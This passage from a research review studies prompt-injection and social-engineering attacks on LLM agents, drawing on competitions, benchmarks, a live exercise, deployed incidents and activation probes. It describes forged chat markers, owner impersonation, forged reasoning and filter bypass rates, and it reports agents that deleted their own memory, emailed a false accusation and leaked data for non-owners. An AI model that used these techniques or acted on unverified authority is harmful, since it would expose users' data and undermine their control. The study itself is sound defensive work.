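The most effective principle also varied by model. Authority worked most often on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, reciprocity on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and social proof and consistency on GPT-5. The ranking of principles for GPT-5 is particularly uncertain because it followed only about 82 attacks in total, an average of 12 per principle.

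Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5 is harder to attack. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 13% on GPT-5, so at most 30% (13/43) of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could also have worked on GPT-5. Transfer from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is more informative. It occurred 88.8% of the time, about twice the overall success rate on DeepSeek-R1, so an attacker who finds a prompt that works on a strong agent can expect it to work on weaker ones.

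### Sellers as the source of the pressure

In a market, the party pressuring an agent has a legitimate reason to talk to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft in which every customer and every business has its own agent. A customer's agent might search for a Mexican restaurant that serves certain dishes and has parking, exchange messages with the agents of several restaurants, receive offers and pay for one. The customers, restaurants and contractors are all synthetic, so the researchers can compute how well each purchase served the customer.

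Their tests of manipulation include sellers who claim authority or social proof. A restaurant, for example, might cite an award or many satisfied diners. Such claims are normal advertising, and a customer's agent should give true ones some weight. They needn't contain any instructions, so separating instructions from data wouldn't protect the agent. The relevant measure is whether the agent makes a worse purchase for the customer than it otherwise would have.

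Bansal and colleagues also found that all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed an advantage 10 to 30 times that of quality. Researchers measuring the effect of a seller's claim therefore have to control the order of the offers, because a boastful seller could otherwise look persuasive just by answering first.

### Getting past a filter

Social framing could also help an attack get past a filter by making it look like ordinary correspondence. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) tested ten types of attack, with 25 handwritten prompts each, against three increasingly strict filters in front of an imaginary email assistant. The first filter searches for suspicious keywords. The second adds patterns for role-play phrases, encoded text and changes of topic, and the third adds checks for manipulative language, fiction and requests unrelated to email.

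| Attack type | Passes keyword filter | Passes second filter | Passes third filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded or disguised text | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Request split into parts | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| Flattery or reward | 64% | 52% | 48% |
| Emotional appeal | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| Threat | 48% | 48% | 32% |
| False claim that the task is finished | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| Fiction or hypothetical | 64% | 36% | 28% |
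| Direct command | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| Instruction inside a data format | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Assigned persona | 68% | 28% | 12% |

An attack counts as a success here whenever the filter accepts the prompt. The simulation is rule-based and runs no language model, so every attack scores 100% when there is no filter. Wang attributes the results for flattery and emotional appeals to the way models learn to be helpful, but the simulation can't test that explanation.

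The ranking also depends heavily on how Wang wrote the prompts and rules. Each prompt accounts for 4 percentage points, and flattery's lead over direct commands at the third filter comes from 12 prompts passing instead of 6. The number of assigned-persona prompts that pass falls from 17 to 3, but the second filter checks specifically for phrases that introduce a role. The pass rate for disguised text rises from 72% at the second filter to 76% at the third, which is odd because the third filter contains all the checks of the second.

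The headline figure for a combined attack, 97.6% for disguised text with an emotional appeal, comes from a formula. Wang treats the two pass rates as independent and adds a bonus ε for attacks that complement each other:

0.76 + 0.44 − (0.76 × 0.44) + ε = 0.976.

Without the bonus, the result is 86.6%. The other 11 points are assumed, and Wang never ran the combined prompts through the filters. The remaining finding, that polite or emotional prose contains fewer of the surface patterns simple filters check for, is modest and plausible.

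### Which kinds of framing the benchmarks contain

A benchmark can only test the framing it contains. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 8,663 attack templates with the six construction classes of their taxonomy. The curated part of the collection has 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the adaptive part has 4,000 sampled from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a defended email assistant. The table shows the shares for the classes closest to social-pressure and persona prompts, and for structural spoofing, which often accompanies them. ASB, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, like AgentDojo, are benchmarks for tool-using agents, and BrowseSafe is a benchmark of injections in web content.

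| Source | Templates | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Structural spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 82% | 51% | 33% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 89% | 0% | 94% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 64% | 0% | 82% |
| All curated templates | 4,663 | 29.5% | 13.6% | 35.3% |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 67% | 4% | 76% |

The curated average, 29.5% of templates with social engineering, depends heavily on two datasets. ASB supplies 43% of the templates, but these are five wrappers repeated with 400 tool names, and none uses social engineering. BrowseSafe supplies about 885 of the roughly 1,376 templates that do. Leaving out ASB would raise the average to about 52%, and leaving out BrowseSafe would lower it to about 14%. The average therefore reflects which datasets were available more than how attackers usually write.

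BrowseSafe matters even more for scenario framing, the class that includes assigned personas, because it contains about 550 of the 634 curated templates in that class. In one of them, the agent is told that it is in a special override mode and must not ask the user for confirmation. Without BrowseSafe, scenario framing would appear in only about 2% of curated templates, less than the 4% in LLMail-Inject. The apparent preference of benchmark authors for scenario framing therefore comes almost entirely from BrowseSafe.

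The difference in social engineering is more robust. The first author checked the labels and found signs that the labelling model had assigned the class too often. The corrected shares were 27.5% for the curated templates and 59.3% for LLMail-Inject, still a gap of about 32 points (95% interval 26 to 37). Damianakis and Psounis take this as a sign that attackers who face a live defence favour constructions that benchmarks neglect. Their evidence comes from a single competition, and their sample over-represents entries that got the assistant to call its email function.

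### What a defence's score leaves out

Suppose a share w of a benchmark's attacks use social engineering. If these succeed against a defence at rate a, and the other attacks succeed at rate b, the overall attack success rate is

A = wa + (1 − w)b.

For InjecAgent and ASB, w is zero, so the score equals b and doesn't depend on a. A defence that stopped none of the attacks that give the model a social reason to comply, but stopped all others, would get a perfect score on both benchmarks while letting through 82% of BrowseSafe's templates.

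AgentDojo has the opposite weakness. Almost all its templates contain social engineering, but the shares of the two categories imply that at least 83% also contain structural spoofing. The important message template, for example, combines a claim to be the user with a tag. A defence that neutralises tags might lower the attack success rate considerably without making the model better at handling the same claim in plain prose. Evaluations also may not use every template equally often. Debenedetti and colleagues used the important message for all 629 pairs in their main comparison of models, so those scores describe one template, not an average over 36.

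None of the four tool-using agent benchmarks in the table contains scenario framing, so a defence could do well on all of them without facing an assigned persona or a fake maintenance mode. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks include several distinct templates for every class, and attacks that people or programs have adapted to a live defence. For social framing, a matched control would be just as useful. AgentDojo lets researchers write their own function to turn an attacker's goal into planted text, so they could run the same 629 pairs with and without a claim of authority.

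The counts also don't show which framing works, since only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject entries in the full collection achieved their goal. A test of whether social engineering helped would have to compare the success rates of entries with and without it, and account for skilled competitors possibly preferring it. Competitors may also have chosen it to get past the filters, which would be consistent with Wang's simulation, rather than because the assistant was susceptible to pressure.

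Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. All thirteen contain instruction manipulation, and five contain structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appear in two incidents, and obfuscation appears in one. Counting documented variants of the attacks would add one more case each of structural spoofing and obfuscation.

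Both cases of social engineering used pretexts. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, the attacker's email asked for secrecy "for compliance". In "Claudy Day", disclosed in March 2026, text sent to Anthropic's claude.ai presented the theft of data as a learning exercise. The two cases of scenario framing were an attack on Claude's computer-use feature in 2024 and one on several coding agents in 2026. In both, the attacker told the model that it was in a safe or test environment. None of the thirteen was classified as an authority claim in prose or as an assigned persona, the two constructions that researchers have studied most in chat.

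Thirteen incidents are too few to show that those constructions fail in practice, and Damianakis and Psounis note that the set favours systems connected to tools. In many of the cases, the attackers used plainly worded instructions but put them where the model would read them and people wouldn't, such as in hidden comments on a code-sharing site or white text in a document.

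## Competitions, live exercises and recorded incidents

Published incidents are mostly attacks that worked, so they don't show how many similar attempts failed. Competitions provide some of that information, because people attack a system under fixed rules and the organisers record every attempt.

### An email assistant with defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack an assistant much like the one in the meeting-notes example. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. Each contestant wrote an email to the user's inbox that had to make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to an outside address or, in one setting, a profit forecast from another email. The user never asked the assistant to send anything, so every success was an indirect injection rather than a jailbreak, as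 in the meeting-notes example.

An email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, no defence flagged it, and the assistant then called its email tool with the right address and text. Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned which of these stages each email had passed, but they never saw the assistant's reply. They could fail any number of times without penalty.

The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, a small open model, or GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on an instruction hierarchy. Three of the defences were a text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activations for signs that its task has changed. The fourth, spotlighting, marks the email text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Some versions of the task combined all four.

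The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Its 621 registered participants, in 292 teams, made 370,724 submissions. The table tracks the submissions that the assistant retrieved.

| Stage reached | Not flagged by a defence | Flagged by a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Also had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
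| Also had the right text | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only about 0.8% of all submissions succeeded completely. Flagged emails made the assistant call the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between getting past a defence and getting the assistant to act. That is plausible, since a blunt order is easy for both a filter and an assistant to recognise. But part of the gap comes from how the contest counted emails. Spotlighting is meant to stop the model from calling the tool, but it doesn't flag anything, so every email sent against it alone counted as unflagged.

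The 0.8% rate includes every draft that a team sent while it was still learning, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the share of teams that eventually solved each task they attempted. For the profit forecast with GPT-4o mini, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge. Against all the defences together, 17% succeeded, so a defence that stops more than 99% of emails can still fail against a team that keeps trying.

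Across the four settings, teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 failed submissions against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. The standard deviations are much larger than the averages (426 for the classifier), so a few teams needed very many attempts. The averages exclude teams that gave up.

A second phase in March and April 2025 added 218 participants, 90,916 submissions and stronger defences, including a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. No email succeeded against GPT-4o mini when it was protected by the full set of defences. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so the result can't be credited to any one of them. With the contest's settings, the combined defences also flagged 10% of a sample of 1,000 ordinary business emails, more than Abdelnabi and colleagues consider acceptable in a deployed product.

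### How much of it was social pressure

One successful email reads like a note from a friend at work. The writer says the boss is shouting, asks for the confirmation right away, and promises pizza and beer in return. The email combines a claimed relationship with urgency, sympathy and a reward. It gives the address and the text to send, and reminds the reader to use "that cool tool". The contest had no version of this email without the social framing, so it is unclear whether the plain request would have worked equally well.

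A language model labelled most of the emails that hadn't triggered the tool, separating those that clearly addressed the assistant from those that seemed to be written to a person. About 17% of the labelled emails seemed to be written to a person in the main phase, and about 43% in the second. This suggests that contestants turned to ordinary-looking correspondence as the defences improved, although the second phase also had different entrants and fewer settings. All the labelled emails had failed, so the labels describe only what contestants tried. An email to a person also needn't apply pressure. One, for example, lists the steps for finishing a project, including sending a confirmation.

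The figures are lower than the share of social engineering Damianakis and Psounis found in their sample from the same contest. They applied that label to any email that gave a social reason to comply, even if it also gave the assistant a direct order.

Five of the most successful teams described their methods, and none named authority, urgency or flattery as its main technique. The three from the main phase all forged the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and one of them found that its success rate fell when it removed the markers. After the organisers began stripping out special markers in the second phase, one team used imitations of them, and another used tags that marked text as the user's. This report classes all these methods as structural spoofing.

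Phi-3 followed direct instructions, while GPT-4o mini was more likely to send the email if doing so looked like part of the summary the user had requested. The second approach hides the conflict between the attacker's instruction and the user's rather than giving the model a social reason to comply, so the model is less likely to apply the instruction hierarchy.

Both models are now old, but the emails still worked on newer ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, counting any unauthorised call to the email tool as a success. The success rate was 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. On benchmarks with fixed attack templates, the rate for GPT-5 had been at most 0.2%. The rate was 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, compared with below 5% on earlier benchmarks.

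The researchers then had GPT-5.4 sort the successful second-phase attacks into twelve families, including authority spoofing and social pressure, and write 500 new emails from the resulting description. They did not revise emails that failed. Ninety emails (18%) worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. These rates combine all twelve families, so they don't show how often the authority-spoofing or social-pressure emails worked.

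### Larger competitions

Two other contests covered more models and a wider range of tasks, and neither placed separate defences around the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which participants tried to make agents break their policies through direct and indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan AI and collaborators including researchers at Meta, covers 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the attack arrived in outside data.

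| Competition | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, main phase | 621 | 2 | 370,724 | About 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | 22 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 | 13 | 272,000 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

Emails in LLMail-Inject also had to get past filters, so its lower rate doesn't mean its models were safer. In all three contests, the overall rate depends partly on how many hopeless attempts people made.

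Although only a small share of attempts succeeded in the 2025 contest, attackers eventually broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. When the researchers reran a subset of the attacks, one query elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries elicited nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. Contestants did better with indirect injections than with direct ones, which fits the models' weak separation of instructions from data.

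In the 2026 contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 200 tries to succeed once against Opus and about 12 against Gemini. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might need fewer. Newer models have since replaced both, so the organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter.

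These totals combine every way of writing an attack. They show that skilled people can still break agents released in 2025, but not how much impersonation, urgency or role-play contributed. Contestants get paid or ranked for any success, so they have no reason to test the same prompt with and without a claim to measure that claim's effect.

### Agents with owners and strangers

The contests tested agents on narrow, prepared tasks. In a live exercise, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) set up agents with email accounts and long-term memory and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them for two weeks. The researchers could behave normally or try to break the agents.

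The paper describes six agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and edit any file in its workspace, including its own instruction files. Some agents also had administrator rights. People reached the agents by email and through Discord, a group chat service.

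Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Anyone else, called a non-owner, could still send it messages. The agent's instructions named its owner but gave it no reliable way to recognise that person.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of agents failing and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so the exercise has no success rates. Several researchers had tried to pose as an owner before one of them found a way that worked.

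### Posing as the owner

Before the successful impersonation, a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash still refused, because the account's permanent Discord ID hadn't changed.

The same person then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the person as Chris based on the display name and the tone of the messages. At the impostor's request, it prepared to shut down its system, deleted the files that stored its memory and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

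A display name is an unusual authority claim because the sender chooses it, yet it appears outside the message, like a role label, and so looks as if it has been verified by the software. The permanent ID was the only identifier the impostor couldn't change, and Ash hadn't checked it in the new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such an ID.

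After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to pose as Chris. She invented an emergency, telling Ash that a named person was threatening Chris and other people, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its entire contact list within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because of a suspended account. The researcher combined a false identity with urgency, so the exercise doesn't show whether Ash would have passed on a calmer accusation from the same "Chris".

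In another attempt to claim ownership, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, saying that he was their real owner, Andy, and that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. Mira's reply listed the signs of social engineering, including urgency and an appeal to authority.

Their check was weaker than their replies suggested. They asked Andy on Discord to confirm his identity and accepted the answer, although an impostor in control of the account would have given the same one. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, which was sensible but meant that an owner who really had lost his accounts couldn't have regained their trust.

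The agent that accepted the false display name ran on Kimi K2.5, while those that rejected the false claim in an email ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The claims also differed, because the email asked the agents to stop trusting an account they already knew. Either difference could explain the result, so these cases don't show that a false display name works better than a false claim in an email.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general cause. The review of 58 studies, completed in September 2026, finds that assistants now deal with several people but often still assign identity and authority as if there were only one user. Standard chat formats have a single "user" role for everything people type. If an owner and a stranger both write under that role, the model has to tell them apart by weaker cues such as a name or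 writing style, both of which the stranger can copy.

### Pressure without a false identity

Other researchers put pressure on the agents without claiming to be their owners. Ash had published an account of its first week online, naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher dismissed each offer as inadequate, and Ash kept offering more. It deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the Discord server.

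Ash refused some demands. It wouldn't reveal the whole memory file, and although it first offered to delete the file, it then called that demand disproportionate. It also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. When Chris told Ash that the server was its own, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made the agent's concessions possible. They also point out that the complaint was justified, unlike most of the stories that researchers told the agents. The conversation is the clearest sign in the exercise that pressure itself can work, since each new concession came after the person expressed hurt or blame. But this was one conversation with one agent, and nobody tested whether calm, repeated requests would have obtained the same concessions.

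In another conversation, a non-owner accused Ash of breaching privacy, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails in a particular format. Ash supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. The deadline might have helped, but a plain request might have been enough, because the agents also ran commands, transferred files and disclosed information for non-owners who gave no reason.

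The agent Jarvis faced a similar request, with an invented project and an approaching deadline. It refused to provide a social security number when asked directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. The wording of the requests could explain this difference, though the deadline can't, because asking for an email looks routine and doesn't reveal that the person wants the number.

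One non-owner used a longer-lasting method. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The document was on an outside site, where he could edit it later. He added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways, such as a security test day when Ash was to try to make other agents shut down. Ash tried this by email. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with another agent without being asked.

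Each holiday works much like an assigned mode because it changes the situation in which the agent is supposed to act. The attack began as a direct injection and became indirect once the instructions came from the outside document. Ash had an ordinary reason to consult that document, having helped write the rules.

### Attempts that failed

The agents resisted several well-known attacks. One researcher, claiming special testing privileges, tried to get an agent to post a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. He also tried an image containing orders, fake commands to switch off safety settings, and made-up administrator tags, some combined with a role-play in which the agent had to answer as cartoon characters. The agent refused all of these, including more than fourteen variations of the tags and role-play.

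Flattery also failed when a researcher praised an agent's technical ability and challenged it to send her an email with a forged sender address. The agent called this unethical and still refused when she described it as a harmless exercise. Jarvis also refused to alter stored emails directly, although a non-owner argued that its access to the files showed that its designers intended it to make such changes.

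The requests the agents refused often looked harmful in themselves, such as forging an email or stealing data. They were less careful with routine tasks that only the owner should have been able to order. This suggests that their training covered harmful requests better than unauthorized ones. The false emergency fits this pattern less well, because Ash spread a serious accusation once it believed that its owner had asked it to.

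A researcher asked Doug and Mira, two agents running the same model, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents later discussed what had happened, and Mira said it would stop accepting such requests from the researcher. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a prompt doesn't work, and a single success is weak evidence that its wording caused the agent to comply.

### Attacks on deployed systems

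Reports about real products are harder to interpret because companies and researchers choose which cases to publish. If 60% of attackers claim authority and the claim makes no difference to their chances, about 60% of successful attacks will still contain such a claim. A collection of incidents can't show that these claims help unless it also includes the number of failed attacks with and without them.

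OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack email was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and listed several ordinary tasks. It said the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and instructed the assistant to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to what it called a compliance validation system.

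The attack worked 50% of the time in testing with one user request, which asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and read every source that might have information about a new employee process. This request gave ChatGPT a reason to follow up on the kind of material the attacker had planted. OpenAI reports no test of the email without its claim of authorisation, so the 50% figure doesn't show how much the claim contributed.

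OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, but it gives no counts. Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen disclosed incidents and found social engineering in only two. These statements can both be true, because OpenAI may receive reports that never become public and is describing only the most effective attacks. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses.

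EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that asked for secrecy "for compliance", needed no click from the victim. The compliance pretext may have served mainly to hide the attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite practitioners' common working assumption that no model behaviour can make an agent safe if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, as did ChatGPT in the restructuring case.

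In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in attacks on roughly thirty organisations. To jailbreak the agent, the operators posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, so the report can't show how much the false identity contributed.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run small office shops. The Wall Street Journal, which hosted one of them, reported in December 2025 that a journalist had shown the agents forged board minutes suspending the powers of a second agent that supervised the shop. The agents accepted the minutes and began to give the stock away. Nobody was harmed, and the newsroom had been trying to mislead the shop, but a real business could lose money in the same way.

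The table classifies these cases and gives the most likely cause of the damage. It also lists the missing control where a login check or a limit on the agent's access would have stopped the attack, whatever its wording.

| Case | Type of attack | Social framing | Main cause of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "Chris" in a private channel | Direct injection | False identity | Missing identity check, made worse by broad permissions |
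| False emergency | Direct injection | False identity and urgency | Missing identity check |
| Complaint about published names | Direct injection | Guilt and blame | Framing |
| List of 124 emails | Direct injection | Blame and urgency | No limit on what non-owners could obtain |
| Shared constitution | Direct, then indirect injection | Invented rules and occasions | Trust in a document that an outsider could edit |
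| ChatGPT and the restructuring email | Indirect injection | Claimed authorisation | Access to private mail and a way to send data out |
| EchoLeak | Indirect injection | Compliance pretext | Access to private data and a way to send it out |
| GTG-1002 | Jailbreak | False professional identity | Framing and divided tasks, with no check of the claimed identity |
| Project Vend | Direct injection | Forged board minutes | No check that the documents were genuine |

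The complaint about published names is the only case where checking identities would not have helped. The researcher used their real name and had a real grievance. Ash mistakenly treated every new demand as part of remedying it.

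## Measurements inside the model

An attack's success rate doesn't show why the attack worked. If an assistant sends meeting notes to a stranger who emailed a request for them, it may have mistaken the email for a message from its user, recognized that the email came from outside and complied anyway, or adopted a persona with no rule against sending the notes. Some researchers have therefore measured what happens inside the model before it answers.

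### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. To test whether the activations h carry information about the role r of a piece of text, a researcher fits weights W and b so that

P(r | h) = softmax(Wh + b)ᵣ

gives the correct role as often as possible. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probe works on new text, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

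Steering is a more direct test of use. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the output changes as predicted, and a random direction of the same length doesn't have the same effect, the model's behaviour depends on that direction. Both methods need access to the activations, which outsiders have only for models whose weights are public.

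### Whose words the model takes them for

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell used probes to study how a model represents the source of a text. In real chats, a user's message has a user tag and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on chats could learn either cue. They avoided this by wrapping each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in five role tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since only the tags differed, the probe could learn only how a tag affects the activations of the words inside it. The trained probe gives the probability of each role for any token.

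The first test of the probe used a conversation with GPT-OSS 20B about growing tomatoes. With correct tags, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role. Without any tags, it scored 83%. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, it still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages into tool tags, as if they had arrived in a web page.

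| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score in tool tags would be close to zero if the tags determined the result. Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags both affect the same internal representation of role, and that style outweighs the tag when they conflict. They call this role confusion.

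The probe was accurate on neutral web text, so tags affect the model's activations when the style doesn't suggest a different source. They may also affect the activations in ways this probe doesn't detect. A second probe, trained on text whose style and tag disagree, could show whether the model still represents the true source elsewhere in its activations.

### Declaring a source in plain words

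Attackers can also state where a text comes from. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 frames around one fixed command, which told an agent to upload a file of login secrets. Seventy-three frames stated a source in words, for instance that the text that followed was from the user. Another 109 copied or altered the markers of chat formats (structural spoofing), and 30 were controls with no hint of a source. The researchers hid each framed command in a web page that the agent had to summarise, and averaged the user score over the words of the command alone.

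Frames that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. The command was the same in every frame, so the claim beside it changed how the model represented the command. However, the five highest-scoring frames all used imitation markers, so a claim in prose may have a weaker effect than a forged tag.

In 1,000 trials on GPT-OSS 20B, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the band with the lowest user scores and 70% in the band with the highest. To check that the score wasn't just a stand-in for the declared source, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression with both:

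log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84D(user) − 0.64D(tool),

where U is the user score from 0 to 1, and each D is 1 if the frame declares that source and 0 otherwise. Raising U by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, whatever the frame declares. The score therefore predicts success beyond the declaration.

Even at the same score U, declaring the user rather than a tool as the source multiplies the odds of success by e^1.48, or about 4.4. Either the probe measures the perceived source imperfectly, or the declaration also affects success in some other way.

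### The forged-reasoning test

Ye and colleagues also tested an attack that adds a passage written to sound like the model's own reasoning, which concludes that the request is allowed. On 313 harmful requests, six models complied at most 4% of the time with the bare requests and with standard jailbreaks, but about 60% of the time with the forged passages.

A language model then reworded each passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On GPT-OSS 20B, the average reasoning score of the passages fell from 79% to 29%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since passages with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and those with plausible ones 63%. A model that was weighing the reasons should have rejected the absurd ones more often, so this attack doesn't seem to work by persuasion.

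Across 626 attempts on GPT-OSS 20B, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest band of reasoning scores to 90% in the highest. This gradient is less informative than it looks because the attempts combine original and reworded passages, which already differ in both score and success.

The rewording shows that style causes the attack to succeed. Ye and colleagues changed the text but not the activations, so they can only infer that the effect passes through the internal role score. Steering the score down without changing the text would test that link.

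A high user score isn't enough for an attack to work, either. In a separate test with 100 web pages, a fake user command without forged reasoning hijacked GPT-OSS 20B 26% of the time and the other models 0% to 2% of the time. Yet GPT-OSS 120B gives user-style text in tool tags almost the same user score as GPT-OSS 20B does. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks, which they refuse without representing the source correctly. The 1,000 agent trials used the model that was easiest to hijack by this method, so the 70% may not carry over to other models.

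### Formal rank and social rank

For the system role, position matters more than the tag. On GPT-OSS 20B, untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% for the system role, while a correctly tagged system prompt scored about 5% when it began 100 tokens in. These scores also helped predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. On 160 prompts from *Control Illusion*, the ratio of system score to user score reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

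Models don't always obey text whose internal representation resembles that of a system prompt. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of instructions fixed and changed only how 14 open models received them. An operator's policy placed first, in the system message, lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model, but won most of them in the GPT-OSS models when those models acted at all. In tasks that involved tools or files, the same labelled policy won more often in every model when it came in a user message, by 6 to 49 points, so the system role itself made the policy less effective in those tasks.

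*Control Illusion* found that models obeyed a CEO or a majority more than the system message. *Who is In Charge?* looks for this difference inside Llama 3.1 8B, using an enlarged set of 120,000 prompts with the same kinds of conflict. A probe used the activations at the last token before the reply to predict whether the reply would satisfy the favoured constraint, the competing one or neither. Its AUROC was above 0.89 in every condition.

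Each probe has a direction in the model's activation space, and two directions can be alike (a cosine similarity near 1) or unrelated (near 0). The directions for the CEO, expert and majority conflicts were alike, but the direction for system/user conflicts was unrelated to all three. The paper concludes that the model represents formal (system/user) and social conflicts in separate subspaces. But, as in *Control Illusion*, only the formal conflicts were spread over two messages, so the separation could reflect the format rather than the kind of authority.

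A second measurement estimated how far each constraint pushed the model towards the first token of its reply. The two constraints pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system/user conflicts and 16.4% of majority/minority conflicts. Among these opposed cases, the push favoured the system message in 10.9% of the system/user conflicts and the majority in 71.7% of the majority/minority conflicts. Llama apparently detected system/user conflicts more often but seldom resolved them in favour of the system message.

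The steering experiment tried to correct this by giving the system message the weight of a majority. It took the difference between the average activations for majority conflicts and for system/user conflicts, and added it to new system/user prompts. Steering instead strengthened one of the instructions regardless of who gave it. In one pair of prompts, the system and user messages conflicted over how often to use the word "like". The steered model used it 20 times when the system message asked for at least ten, and 339 times when the system message asked for fewer than two.

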